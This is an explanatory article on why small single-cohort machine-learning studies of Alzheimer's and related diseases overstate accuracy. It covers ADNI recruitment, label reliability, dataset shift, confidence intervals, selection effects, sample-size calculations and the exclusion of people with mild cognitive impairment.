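# External validation and generalisability of small single-cohort machine-learning studies in neurodegenerative disease diagnosis

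## What a single-cohort diagnostic study measures

Neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's destroy nerve cells over years or decades. Doctors still diagnose them largely from symptoms, interviews and tests of memory or movement. Since the 2000s, researchers have tried to support that judgement with machine learning. They take measurements such as brain scans, blood proteins or voice recordings from people who already have a diagnosis, and train a program called a classifier to predict the diagnosis from these measurements. The data usually come from a cohort, a group that one project recruited under its own entry rules and examined by its own procedures.

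Many of these studies report an accuracy of 90% or more on a few hundred people from a single cohort. Generalisability is the extent to which that accuracy would hold for other people. External validation tests this directly by running the unchanged classifier on people from a different cohort, place or period, and the accuracy often falls.

### One study from start to finish

*FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Altun and Cetinok, 2026) followed the usual design. Its data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American project that has tracked volunteers since the mid-2000s and shares its records with outside researchers. Most Alzheimer's classifiers are trained on ADNI data. The study's 791 participants included 365 cognitively normal people (CN), 273 with mild cognitive impairment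 (MCI, a measurable decline too slight to count as dementia), and 153 with Alzheimer's dementia.

FastSurfer, a program that outlines brain structures automatically, turned each person's MRI scan into a short list of numbers, or features. These included the volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala, which shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and of the fluid-filled ventricles, which grow, as well as the thickness of several regions of cortex. The hippocampi averaged 7,699 mm³ in the normal group and 6,027 mm³ in the Alzheimer's group. The standard deviations were around 900 to 1,000 mm³, so the two groups overlap substantially and no single cut-off separates them cleanly.

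Altun and Cetinok then set aside 159 people at random and trained six types of classifier on the other 632. The final model separated Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition with 93.3% accuracy when it used the scan features together with age, sex, education, a genetic risk marker and the score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE, a 30-point test of memory and thinking). With the scan features alone, accuracy was 85.6%. For classifying people into all three groups, accuracy was 69.8% with all the inputs and 50.9% with the scan features alone.

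### What the accuracy figures mean

Altun and Cetinok published only rates, but the counts are easy to recover. A fifth of each group is 31 Alzheimer's patients and 73 normal participants, and only one set of whole numbers fits the rates they report for the scan-only model.

| | Clinicians' label: Alzheimer's | Clinicians' label: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Alzheimer's | 23 | 7 | 30 |
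| Classifier: normal | 8 | 66 | 74 |
| Total | 31 | 73 | 104 |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier put in the right group (89 of 104, or 86%). Sensitivity is the share of patients it correctly identified (23 of 31, or 74%), and specificity is the share of normal people it correctly identified (66 of 73, or 90%). Accuracy can overstate a classifier's performance when one group is much larger than the other. A program that labelled everybody normal would be 70% accurate here. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem by giving the two groups equal weight. It would be 50% for that program and is 82% for the classifier.

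All of these depend on where the researchers set the cut-off between "Alzheimer's" and "normal", but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen normal person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scan-only model had an AUC of 0.901, and the model with the MMSE had an AUC of 0.990.

A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, which is 23 of 30 (77%) in the table. It depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 50 of 1,000 people tested had Alzheimer's dementia, the classifier would flag 37 of those 50 and 91 of the other 950, so only 29% of its flags would be right.

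### Cross-validation and the held-out test

A classifier can fit quirks of the people it was trained on, so its score on those same people is weak evidence of how well it would classify others. Altun and Cetinok used five-fold cross-validation within their 632 training participants. They divided the participants into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test set. They used the average of the five scores to guide their choice of settings.

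Choosing the best scorer introduces a small bias of its own, because some of the winner's lead may be luck. Hence the 159 people set aside at the start, whom the researchers used only for the final evaluation. On the three-group task the model scored 70.7% in cross-validation and 69.8% on the held-out people, which is about as close as anyone could ask for. (Both procedures fail if information about the test people leaks into training, a common fault in this literature.)

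Cross-validation and a held-out test are both forms of internal validation, because the test participants come from the same cohort as the training data. ADNI's scans come from many hospitals and three manufacturers' machines, so they vary more than one clinic's would, but a random split distributes scans from every hospital and machine across the training and test sets. Participants in both sets also met the same entry criteria and received their labels in the same way. Altun and Cetinok therefore describe the close agreement between their two scores as internal consistency, not external validation.

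### Who gets into a research cohort

The first ADNI protocol set targets of 200 people with early Alzheimer's disease, 400 with MCI and 200 normal controls, to be recruited through flyers, press releases, direct mail, paid advertisements and celebrity spokespersons. These targets, rather than a sample of the general population, determined the proportion of patients in the cohort, so that proportion cannot be used to estimate how common the disease is anywhere.

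Volunteers had to be between 55 and 90, speak English or Spanish, accept repeated scans over several years, and bring a study partner who could report on how they coped with daily life. For the second phase, ADNI (2010) also required new participants to be willing to have a lumbar puncture. People who agree to all this are not typical of their age group. The normal participants in Altun and Cetinok's sample had an average of 16.5 years of education, roughly a college degree. Perrin, Franklin and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core* that 96% of the first 100 ADNI participants whose brains were autopsied were non-Hispanic White.

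The exclusions matter at least as much. ADNI's first protocol excluded people who scored above a set limit on the Hachinski scale, a checklist for signs of dementia caused by strokes and poor blood supply, or on a scale of depressive symptoms. According to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*, screening also removes people from the dementia group if their symptoms probably come from another disease, such as frontotemporal dementia or Parkinson's disease. Altun and Cetinok also list severe cerebrovascular disease, significant head trauma and major psychiatric disorders as exclusions.

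The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) designed its cohort to resemble the population of a drug trial, and a trial of an Alzheimer's drug needs clear cases of the disease. A memory clinic also sees patients who have had strokes, are depressed, or have two diseases at once, and the doctor has to work out what is causing their symptoms. A study that compares people with Alzheimer's dementia to healthy volunteers does not test whether a model can tell these causes apart. The mix of cases in a test can also change the measured accuracy by itself, which epidemiologists call a spectrum effect.

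### What the label rests on

Classifiers in these studies learn to reproduce a diagnostic label, so the label needs as much scrutiny as the scan. In ADNI's first phase, a clinician assigned it with the help of the MMSE, the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR, an interview-based scale on which 0 means no dementia, 0.5 very mild and 1 mild) and delayed recall of a short story. Participants with Alzheimer's dementia had to have an MMSE score of 20 to 26, a CDR of 0.5 or 1 and impaired recall, and to meet the standard clinical criteria for "probable" Alzheimer's disease. Normal participants needed an MMSE score of 24 to 30, a CDR of 0 and adequate recall. For somebody with 16 or more years of schooling, recall was adequate at nine or more points out of 25 and impaired at eight or fewer. People with MCI had a memory complaint, impaired recall and a CDR of 0.5, but could largely manage their daily lives.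 ADNI adjusted these criteria "so that the three groups do not overlap".

Some researchers make the groups even more distinct. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) split MCI into progressive cases, which became Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, and stable cases, which did not. They also dropped normal and Alzheimer's participants whose diagnosis later changed, because they considered those labels less reliable. The labels probably are less reliable, but dropping these participants also removes people who were already hard to classify.

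The entry criteria account for part of the 93.3%. ADNI used the MMSE to help assign participants to groups, so a classifier given the MMSE score is partly recovering ADNI's entry rule. Altun and Cetinok point this out and caution against reading the combined result as the performance of MRI. The fairer figure for the scan is 85.6%.

None of the three instruments detects the disease process. Pathologists define Alzheimer's disease by two protein deposits in the brain, amyloid plaques and tau tangles. They can examine these directly only after death, although PET scans and spinal fluid give good evidence during life. Perrin and colleagues compared the last clinical diagnosis with the autopsy for those first 100 ADNI participants. Of the 91 people whose symptoms clinicians had attributed to Alzheimer's disease, 72 had enough plaques and tangles to account for dementia and 19 did not. Of the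 nine people without the diagnosis, four had the pathology and five did not. The paper gives 79% as the specificity of clinical diagnosis, but 72 of 91 is a positive predictive value. The specificity is 21% (5 of the 24 people without the pathology), and this estimate is very unreliable because almost everyone in the series had dementia.

The error rate was similar in a much larger series. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia*, analysed 6,363 autopsies from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools standardised records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. About 20% of people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia lacked Alzheimer's pathology. The predictive value of a "probable Alzheimer's" diagnosis ranged from 58% to 80%, depending on how much pathology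 the researchers required. Among 32 living patients with the typical, memory-led form of the disease, 78% had positive PET scans for both amyloid and tau. Diagnosis can be less accurate outside specialist centres like these. In *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, the clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease had a specificity of only 47% among people with dementia.

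Suppose that one in five of the 31 Alzheimer's patients in the table above also lacked the pathology. A perfect detector of plaques and tangles would classify those six people as negative, and the study would count them as errors, giving a sensitivity of about 81%. A classifier that detects hippocampal shrinkage from any cause could score higher by making the same mistakes as the clinicians. The one-in-five rate is only a rough guide, because people who come to autopsy are older and mostly sicker than ADNI's volunteers. Still, an accuracy of 93% in a study like this means 93% agreement with ADNI's clinicians, and the classifier may be right about the disease more or less often than that.

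### A second cohort, and how it can differ

External validation needs data collected by other groups, and a few cohorts supply most of it. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) most resembles ADNI, with similar entry rules and scanning procedures. The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) is a smaller American collection of brain scans that assigns its labels differently. For Parkinson's disease, the usual source is the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), launched by the Michael J. Fox Foundation in 2010. It follows people from soon after diagnosis, along with healthy volunteers and people at raised risk.

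Wen and colleagues trained on ADNI and prepared three test sets: 100 patients and 100 normal people held back from ADNI, all of AIBL, and all of OASIS. The ADNI test is internal validation and the other two are external. Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues (2020) argue in *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models* that every cohort's entry rules and procedures make it unrepresentative in some way, so even a good external result does not prove that a model will generalise. They found substantial differences between ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a European cohort whose clinical and scanning procedures were deliberately aligned with ADNI's. In their scheme, a prospective study, regulatory approval and a cost-benefit assessment all come after external validation.

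A difference between training and test populations is called dataset shift. Let X stand for the measurements and Y for the diagnosis. In *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the measurements. A different scanner is the standard example. If a new hospital's machine and software read every hippocampus 5% too small, the average normal person in Altun and Cetinok's sample would lose 385 mm³ on paper, nearly a quarter of the gap between the normal and Alzheimer's averages. A fixed cut-off would then flag more healthy people. (Strictly, textbooks reserve the term for cases where a given measurement still implies the same diagnosis, which a biased scanner also upsets.)

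Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each diagnosis. In the data that Wen and colleagues assembled, Alzheimer's patients made up half of the combined patient and normal groups in ADNI (336 of 666) but only 15% in AIBL (76 of 505). A classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity in both cohorts would therefore have a much lower positive predictive value in AIBL.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given the measurements. OASIS assigns labels from the CDR alone and has no MCI category, so it counts people with MCI as Alzheimer's patients. A person with a CDR of 0.5, mild memory loss and a slightly small hippocampus could therefore be labelled MCI in ADNI and Alzheimer's in OASIS.

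These shifts require different remedies. A clinic that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can correct for label shift with arithmetic, and scanning the same people on two machines can reveal a scanner's bias. Concept shift is harder to address because adjusting the measurements cannot reveal that the label's meaning has changed. Researchers have to compare the diagnostic criteria or collect new labelled cases. In practice, these shifts occur together. Moving from ADNI to OASIS changes the scanning parameters, the entry rules and the definition of a patient, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which change caused it.

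## Statistical limits of a few hundred participants

A small training set produces a badly fitted classifier, and a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of its accuracy. These problems are easy to confuse because a badly fitted classifier can still score well on a test set by chance.

### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

A model classifies each person in a test set either correctly or incorrectly, so measuring its accuracy on n people is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. If the true accuracy is p, the measured accuracy varies from one test set to the next with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for 40 people and 2.1 for 200. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

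A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For accuracies near 100%, the Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors. With an observed accuracy p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A classifier that is right about 36 of 40 people and one that is right about 180 of 200 both have an observed accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 77% to 96% for the first and 85% to 93% for the second.

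Altun and Cetinok's scan-only model classified 89 of 104 people correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 91%. The sensitivity of 74% is much less certain, with an interval of 57% to 86%, because it is based on only the 31 patients. The close match between their cross-validated and held-out scores on the three-group task was also partly due to chance, since the standard error with 159 people is 3.6 percentage points.

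### Why cross-validation does not remove the error

Cross-validation tests each participant once, so a study of 300 people yields 300 test predictions, compared with 60 if a fifth of the participants were held out. For an observed accuracy of 90%, this narrows the Wilson interval from 80–95% to 86–93%. But all the predictions still come from the 300 people who happened to enrol, and repeating the cross-validation with different splits adds no new participants.

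Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how large the remaining error is. He generated artificial data for two groups, trained a simple classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. He cross-validated both by leave-one-out, which tests one person at a time after training on all the others, and with 50 random splits, each holding out a fifth of the sample. The table compares the actual errors with the error bars a researcher would calculate from the spread of scores across the folds (the successive test portions). About one result in ten fell outside the actual range.

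| People | Leave-one-out, calculated | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 splits, calculated | 50 splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The calculated error bars are too small because the usual formula treats the scores from different splits as independent. In 50 random splits, each person appears in the test portion about ten times, and any two training sets share most of their members. More splits therefore make the calculated error smaller without adding information. Varoquaux also repeated the experiment with a classifier built from the rule that had generated the data, so it needed no training. The errors were almost the same, so they came from chance differences in who was sampled, not from unstable training.

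The common rule of thumb of ±10 points for 100 people applies to a true accuracy of 75%, and the error is smaller near 100%. A binomial calculation gives a range of 68% to 82% for a classifier with 75% accuracy and 85% to 95% for one with 90%. The uncertainty can be larger in real data because brain scans often include related measurements that do not count as separate observations.

Papers on dementia still present the spread across folds as evidence against chance. *NeuroNet-AD* (2025) reports an accuracy of 98.20 ± 0.50% over five folds of ADNI data, and uses t-tests across those folds to argue that its lead over other models is not due to sampling variability. *X-ViTCNN* (2026) derives an interval of 97.10% to 98.86% from 50 repeated runs on ADNI. Its interval for precision (positive predictive value) extends to 100.19%, which is impossible. Such intervals show how much the score changes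 when researchers rerun the procedure on the same cohort, but leave out the variation that would come from recruiting different people.

### Fitting a model when features outnumber people

Suppose a study measures two features per person and plots each person as a point. A straight line can divide any three points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. With three features, a flat plane can do the same for four people. In general, n − 1 features are enough to separate n people perfectly, whatever their labels. A classifier with 299 features, far fewer than the tens of thousands a brain scan supplies, could therefore reach 100% accuracy on 300 training participants even if a coin toss had decided each diagnosis.

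A model overfits when it learns accidents of the training sample along with any real pattern. Selecting features beforehand does not necessarily help. If a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant measurements for a difference between patients and controls at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will pass by chance. Researchers also commonly penalise large weights, which pulls the model's predictions towards the average. But they have to estimate the right penalty from the same data, and Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, warn that this estimate is least reliable in small samples, where overfitting is worst.

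Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested whether validation detects the problem. They generated random data for 20 to 1,000 simulated people, with 50 features each, and assigned half the people to each of two groups, so no classifier could do better than 50%. They then selected the most promising features, usually ten, tuned the classifier's settings and estimated its accuracy, repeating the process 50 times at each sample size.

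Estimates from a held-out test set were close to 50% at every sample size, as were those from nested cross-validation, which repeats feature selection and tuning from scratch inside each training portion. When the researchers selected features and tuned settings on everybody before cross-validating, a form of data leakage, the estimates were well above 50%. The excess was largest in the smallest samples and still visible at 1,000 people. Feature selection caused most of it. The excess also grew with the ratio of features to people, so a sample size means little unless the reader also knows how many measurements the researchers started with.

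In a further experiment, Vabalas and colleagues made ten of the 50 features informative. Accuracy estimates from sound validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with 700 people. Estimates from faulty validation were higher, and often reached 100% with fewer than 60 people. Small training sets make classifiers worse, so a small study with sound validation should on average report a lower accuracy than a large one. When small studies report higher accuracies, as reviews often find, there has to be another explanation, such as selective reporting, faulty validation or unusually uniform participants.

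A model's cross-validated score can fall sharply on a separate test set. *An Explainable MRI-Conditioned Generative Framework for Gene-Feature Representations in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) includes a classifier that uses genetic data from ADNI. Its AUC was 0.954 in cross-validation and 0.646 on a separate test set, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.785. Although the interval is wide, its upper end is well below 0.954, so overfitting is a likelier explanation than an unlucky test set. On AddNeuroMed data, however, the AUC of the project's combined model of scans and genes rose from 0.732 in cross-validation to 0.869 in the test. The test interval ran from 0.677 to 0.980, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

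### Subsampling experiments on real scans

Artificial data do not show how much these effects matter with real patients. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a large sample of MRI data from 934 people with major depression and 934 healthy controls, with 58,255 features per scan. A support-vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, reached 61% accuracy on the full dataset.

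The researchers then simulated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples at each sample size from 4 to 150 and running leave-one-out cross-validation on each sample. With 20 people, accuracies ranged from 10% to 95%. With 100 people, they ranged from 35% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Accuracy was 70% or higher in 13% of the samples of 20 and 2% of the samples of 100.

Flint and colleagues also varied the sizes of the training and test sets separately, which ordinary cross-validation does not allow. With one fixed classifier trained on 1,254 people, test sets of 20 gave accuracies from 35% to 95%, and test sets of 100 gave 51% to 79%. When they varied the size of the training set and tested on 300 people, no classifier scored above about 70%. Nearly all the very high accuracies therefore came from small test sets. They concluded that researchers with a promising model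 from a small sample should test it on many more people rather than discard it.

The measurement error also applies to dementia, because it depends on the number of test participants and the true accuracy, not on the disease. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans produced the same pattern. The spread would be somewhat narrower for a classifier with 90% accuracy than for one with 61%. The finding that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 30 training participants probably does not apply to dementia. Depression is only faintly visible in these scans, so the classifier had little to learn.

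Alzheimer's dementia affects the brain much more strongly, and more training data does help to detect it. Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, trained a neural network to separate Alzheimer's patients from controls on between 600 and 3,200 ADNI scans. Accuracy rose with the amount of data and levelled off near 86%. ADNI scans its volunteers repeatedly, so the number of people was smaller than the number of scans. Even so, a network trained on a few hundred people would probably become more accurate with more data.

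Pretraining a network on a larger dataset may not make up for a small sample. In *Mind the Gap*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took a network trained to estimate age from the scans of 53,542 people and adapted it to recognise Alzheimer's dementia, using 1,272 patients and controls from ADNI, AIBL and a Singapore cohort. Over 50 random splits, it did about as well as a network trained from scratch. It had no advantage even when the researchers cut the development data from 997 people to 50. They suggest that learning to predict age is poor preparation for recognising Alzheimer's disease, so a different starting task might work better.

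### Choosing the best of many results

Chance errors go in both directions, but they do not cancel out across the literature because researchers choose which results to report. Suppose a team tries 20 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 85% and tests each on 100 people, giving a standard error of 3.6 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best score would average between 91% and 92%. With 400 test people, it would average about 88%.

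Classifiers tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the expected lead of the best one. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, that lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 the lead halves, and the best of the 20 would score about 88% on 100 people.

Varoquaux demonstrated this on brain activity recorded while a volunteer looked at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session so that no method should beat 50%, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. On all 12 sessions the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. On six sessions the best variant reached 57%, and on four sessions 71%. Any of these variants would have looked like a reasonable choice in a published paper. (The average score also shifted between subsets of sessions, so selection accounts for only part of the 71%.)

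With a large test set, the top-scoring model is less likely to have scored well by chance. In a 2018 competition that Flint and colleagues describe, 49 teams tried to detect depression from MRI and reached accuracies of 60% to 65% on a large independent test set. Smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

A final held-out test like Altun and Cetinok's protects against selection within a study, but not against selection between studies. If many teams each tested a classifier with 85% true accuracy on 40 people, 26% of the teams would score 90% or more by chance. If journals published only those results, the published accuracies would average 92%, even though every team had tested its classifier properly. With 200 test people per team, only about 3% of the teams would reach 90%.

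Reuse of public cohorts mixes the two kinds of selection. When one team publishes a design that did well on ADNI, others modify it and test their versions on the same volunteers. Over the years, the field favours designs that suit those volunteers, even if every team keeps its own test set hidden until the end. The scoping review *The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (2026) covers 46 studies that used a single public dataset of EEG (electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp) in dementia. If all 46 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.2 standard errors.

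Computer scientists have proposed a "reusable holdout", which adds noise to test scores to keep researchers from adapting their models to quirks of the test set. Varoquaux considers it an elegant improvement but points out that it cannot make scores from a small test set precise.

Small samples also make rankings of methods less reliable. According to the systematic review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), about 40% of studies had fewer than 200 participants and nearly a quarter had fewer than 100, so many reported differences between models could be due to chance. Testing two models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, but often not enough to tell the models apart. If a new model correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 people and an old one 87, the evidence for the new model is strongest when they disagree on only three people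 and the new model is right each time. Even if the models were equally accurate, three disagreements would all favour the same model a quarter of the time.

### How many people a study needs

An old rule of thumb requires ten patients for every parameter in a model, meaning every weight estimated during fitting. Riley and colleagues replace it with four calculations for models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the largest result is the minimum sample size. The calculations depend on P, the number of candidate parameters. P includes parameters for features the researchers tried and dropped, because trying them already creates a chance to overfit.

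One calculation limits overfitting directly. Let S be the factor by which a researcher would have to shrink the model's predictions towards the average to make them fit new people. The usual target is 0.9, or 10% shrinkage. The required number of people is

N = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

Here R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much better the model predicts than a guess based only on how common the disease is. Its maximum is 0.75 when half of the participants are patients. A higher R² reduces the number of participants needed, which is a fair argument for small studies of clear-cut dementia.

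Take a study of 150 patients and 150 controls, and assume that the model reaches half of the maximum, an R² of 0.375. The four calculations then give these minimum sizes:

| Target | 10 parameters | 20 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of disease known to within 5 points | 385 | 385 |
| Average error in a person's predicted probability of 5 points or less | 588 | 1,118 |
| Shrinkage of 10% or less | 186 | 372 |
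| Measure of model fit inflated by 0.05 or less | 207 | 414 |

With ten parameters, 300 people are enough to control overfitting but too few for accurate individual probabilities, which would be off by about 7 points on average. With 20 parameters the study misses every target. If the researchers had started with 100 brain measurements, the shrinkage target alone would require 1,856 people. (The target for disease frequency means little here, because the researchers fixed the proportion of patients themselves.)

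These numbers are for logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning methods such as neural networks may need more than ten times as many patients per feature, and may overfit badly even with over 200 per feature.

The formula also appears to underestimate the sample size needed for highly accurate models. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, compared it with simulations of a ten-parameter model in which 20% of people had the disease. At an AUC of 0.70, the formula required 1,051 people and the simulation 1,037, but at an AUC of 0.90 the formula required only 255 and the simulation 482. When a model separates two groups almost perfectly, fitting tends to produce extreme weights and predicted probabilities too close to 0 or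 1. Many published dementia classifiers have an AUC of 0.90 or more, so the 186 and 207 in the table are probably too low.

Testing an existing model on new people requires a separate sample size calculation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) bases this calculation on how precisely the main performance measures need to be estimated. These include the AUC and measures of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. One calibration measure is the slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, 347 people were needed to estimate the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide, but 949 were needed to estimate the slope with an interval 0.3 wide.

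The 300-person study could serve as an external test of a classifier developed elsewhere. If that classifier had a true AUC of 0.90, good calibration and roughly bell-shaped scores in both groups, the interval for the AUC would run from about 0.86 to 0.94, which is narrow enough for most purposes. The interval for the calibration slope would run from about 0.78 to 1.22, and narrowing it to the target width of 0.3 would take about 650 people. A study of 300 people can therefore show whether a classifier ranks patients above controls, but it is too small to establish whether 80% of people with a predicted risk of 80% have the disease.

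Researchers with only these 300 participants must decide whether to hold some out for testing. Holding out 60 would leave an AUC interval from about 0.82 to 0.98 and a smaller training set. Riley and colleagues advise against splitting. They prefer to develop the model on all the participants and estimate its optimism by resampling, for example by refitting it to many random samples drawn from them. This advice is in tension with Flint and colleagues' call for large test sets, but 60 people would be too few for that. With 300 participants, it seems better to use resampling that repeats every step of feature selection, then test the model on an external dataset.

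### What a larger sample cannot fix

All of these calculations assume that the test participants are a random sample of the people on whom doctors will use the classifier. ADNI's volunteers are not a random sample of any clinic's patients. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of ADNI-like volunteers but only 80% of patients at an ordinary memory clinic. A test on 1,000 ADNI-like volunteers would give an interval from 88% to 92%, which excludes the clinic's 80%. Testing 10,000 volunteers would only narrow the interval around 90%.

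*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026) separates the two problems experimentally. Like growth charts, its models estimate the normal range of brain measurements at each age and flag people who fall outside it. The researchers trained them on healthy people from OASIS-3, a later release of the OASIS collection, varying both the number of people and their mix of ages and sexes. They repeated the analysis in AIBL. Larger samples gave more stable models, but when the ages in the training sample did not match those of the people tested, the models made errors in a consistent direction about who was abnormal.

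## What happens when people with mild cognitive impairment are left out

Many dementia studies train and test a classifier only on people with dementia and people with normal cognition. They leave out everyone with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), who are often the hardest to diagnose.

In Altun and Cetinok's study, the accuracy of the scan-only model fell from 85.6% with two groups to 50.9% when people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) were included as a third. Part of that fall is due to having three possible answers instead of two, which leaves more room for error. But labelling everybody normal would be correct for about 70% of the people in the two-group test and 46% in the three-group test. The model's accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher than that without the MCI group, and only 5 points higher with it.

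### Three effects in one worked example

A hypothetical marker, such as a score for brain shrinkage, rises as the disease advances. Within each diagnostic group, its values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in people with normal cognition, 1 in people with MCI and 2 in people with dementia.

For two such curves whose averages differ by d, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Dementia and normal cognition are 2 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.92. Dementia and MCI are 1 apart, which gives 0.76. If the comparison group is half normal and half MCI, the AUC is the average of the two, 0.84. The marker and the dementia patients are the same in both tests, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.84 comes entirely from leaving people with MCI out of the comparison group.

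With the cut-off at 1, midway between the dementia and normal averages, the marker has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 84% among normal people. Among people with MCI, the specificity is 50%, because their average equals the cut-off.

Leaving people with MCI out of the training data causes a separate problem, because the model cannot learn where MCI ends and dementia begins. A researcher who has data only on cognitively normal people and people with dementia has no reason to put the cut-off anywhere but 1. In a memory clinic where 30% of patients have dementia, 40% have MCI and 30% are normal, that cut-off correctly classifies 70% of people as having dementia or not. A cut-off of 1.95 would raise this to 78%, but it would miss nearly half of the dementia cases. Choosing between the two means weighing missed dementia cases against false positives, and a researcher without MCI data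 cannot tell that there is a choice to make.

If the training data include no one with MCI, a model that uses more than one marker can also learn the wrong weights for separating dementia from MCI. Suppose that marker A changes early, with an average of 0 in normal people and 2 in both MCI and dementia. Marker B changes late, with an average of 0 in normal people and MCI and 1 in dementia. If the markers vary independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1, the best weighted sum for telling dementia from normal cognition gives A twice the weight of B and has an AUC of 0.94. The same sum separates dementia from MCI with an AUC of only 0.62, because A has the same average in both groups and only adds noise. Marker B alone would have an AUC of 0.76.

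The remaining effect concerns disease frequency. Researchers often recruit similar numbers of patients and controls, a ratio that no clinic has. The table shows results for the single marker, with its cut-off at 1, in three groups. The last column shows what the positive predictive value would be if everyone without dementia had normal cognition.

| People tested | Dementia | MCI | Normal | Positive predictive value | The same, with no MCI |
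|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced research sample | 50% | 0% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| Memory clinic | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 69% |
| Older general population | 5% | 15% | 80% | 17% | 22% |

In the clinic, the lower frequency of dementia reduces the positive predictive value from 84% to 69%, and the presence of patients with MCI reduces it further, to 50%. A clinic that corrected the published result only for its own frequency of dementia would therefore expect 69% of flagged patients to have dementia, but only half would. This label-shift correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but specificity falls from 84% in the research sample to 65% among all the clinic's patients without dementia. In the general population, the lower frequency of dementia accounts for nearly all of the fall in predictive value.

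### The size of the bias in medical research

Doctors knew about this problem long before anyone trained a classifier on brain scans. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if the study doesn't include a broad enough range of people with and without it. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for bowel cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which both looked promising in early studies but later proved disappointing.

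Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the diagnostic threshold, so its measured accuracy depends on how many such people are in the sample. In their hypothetical example, the sensitivity and specificity of a test for bacterial infection are both 97% in a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. In a cross-section of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct under the first pair of figures and 50% under the second.

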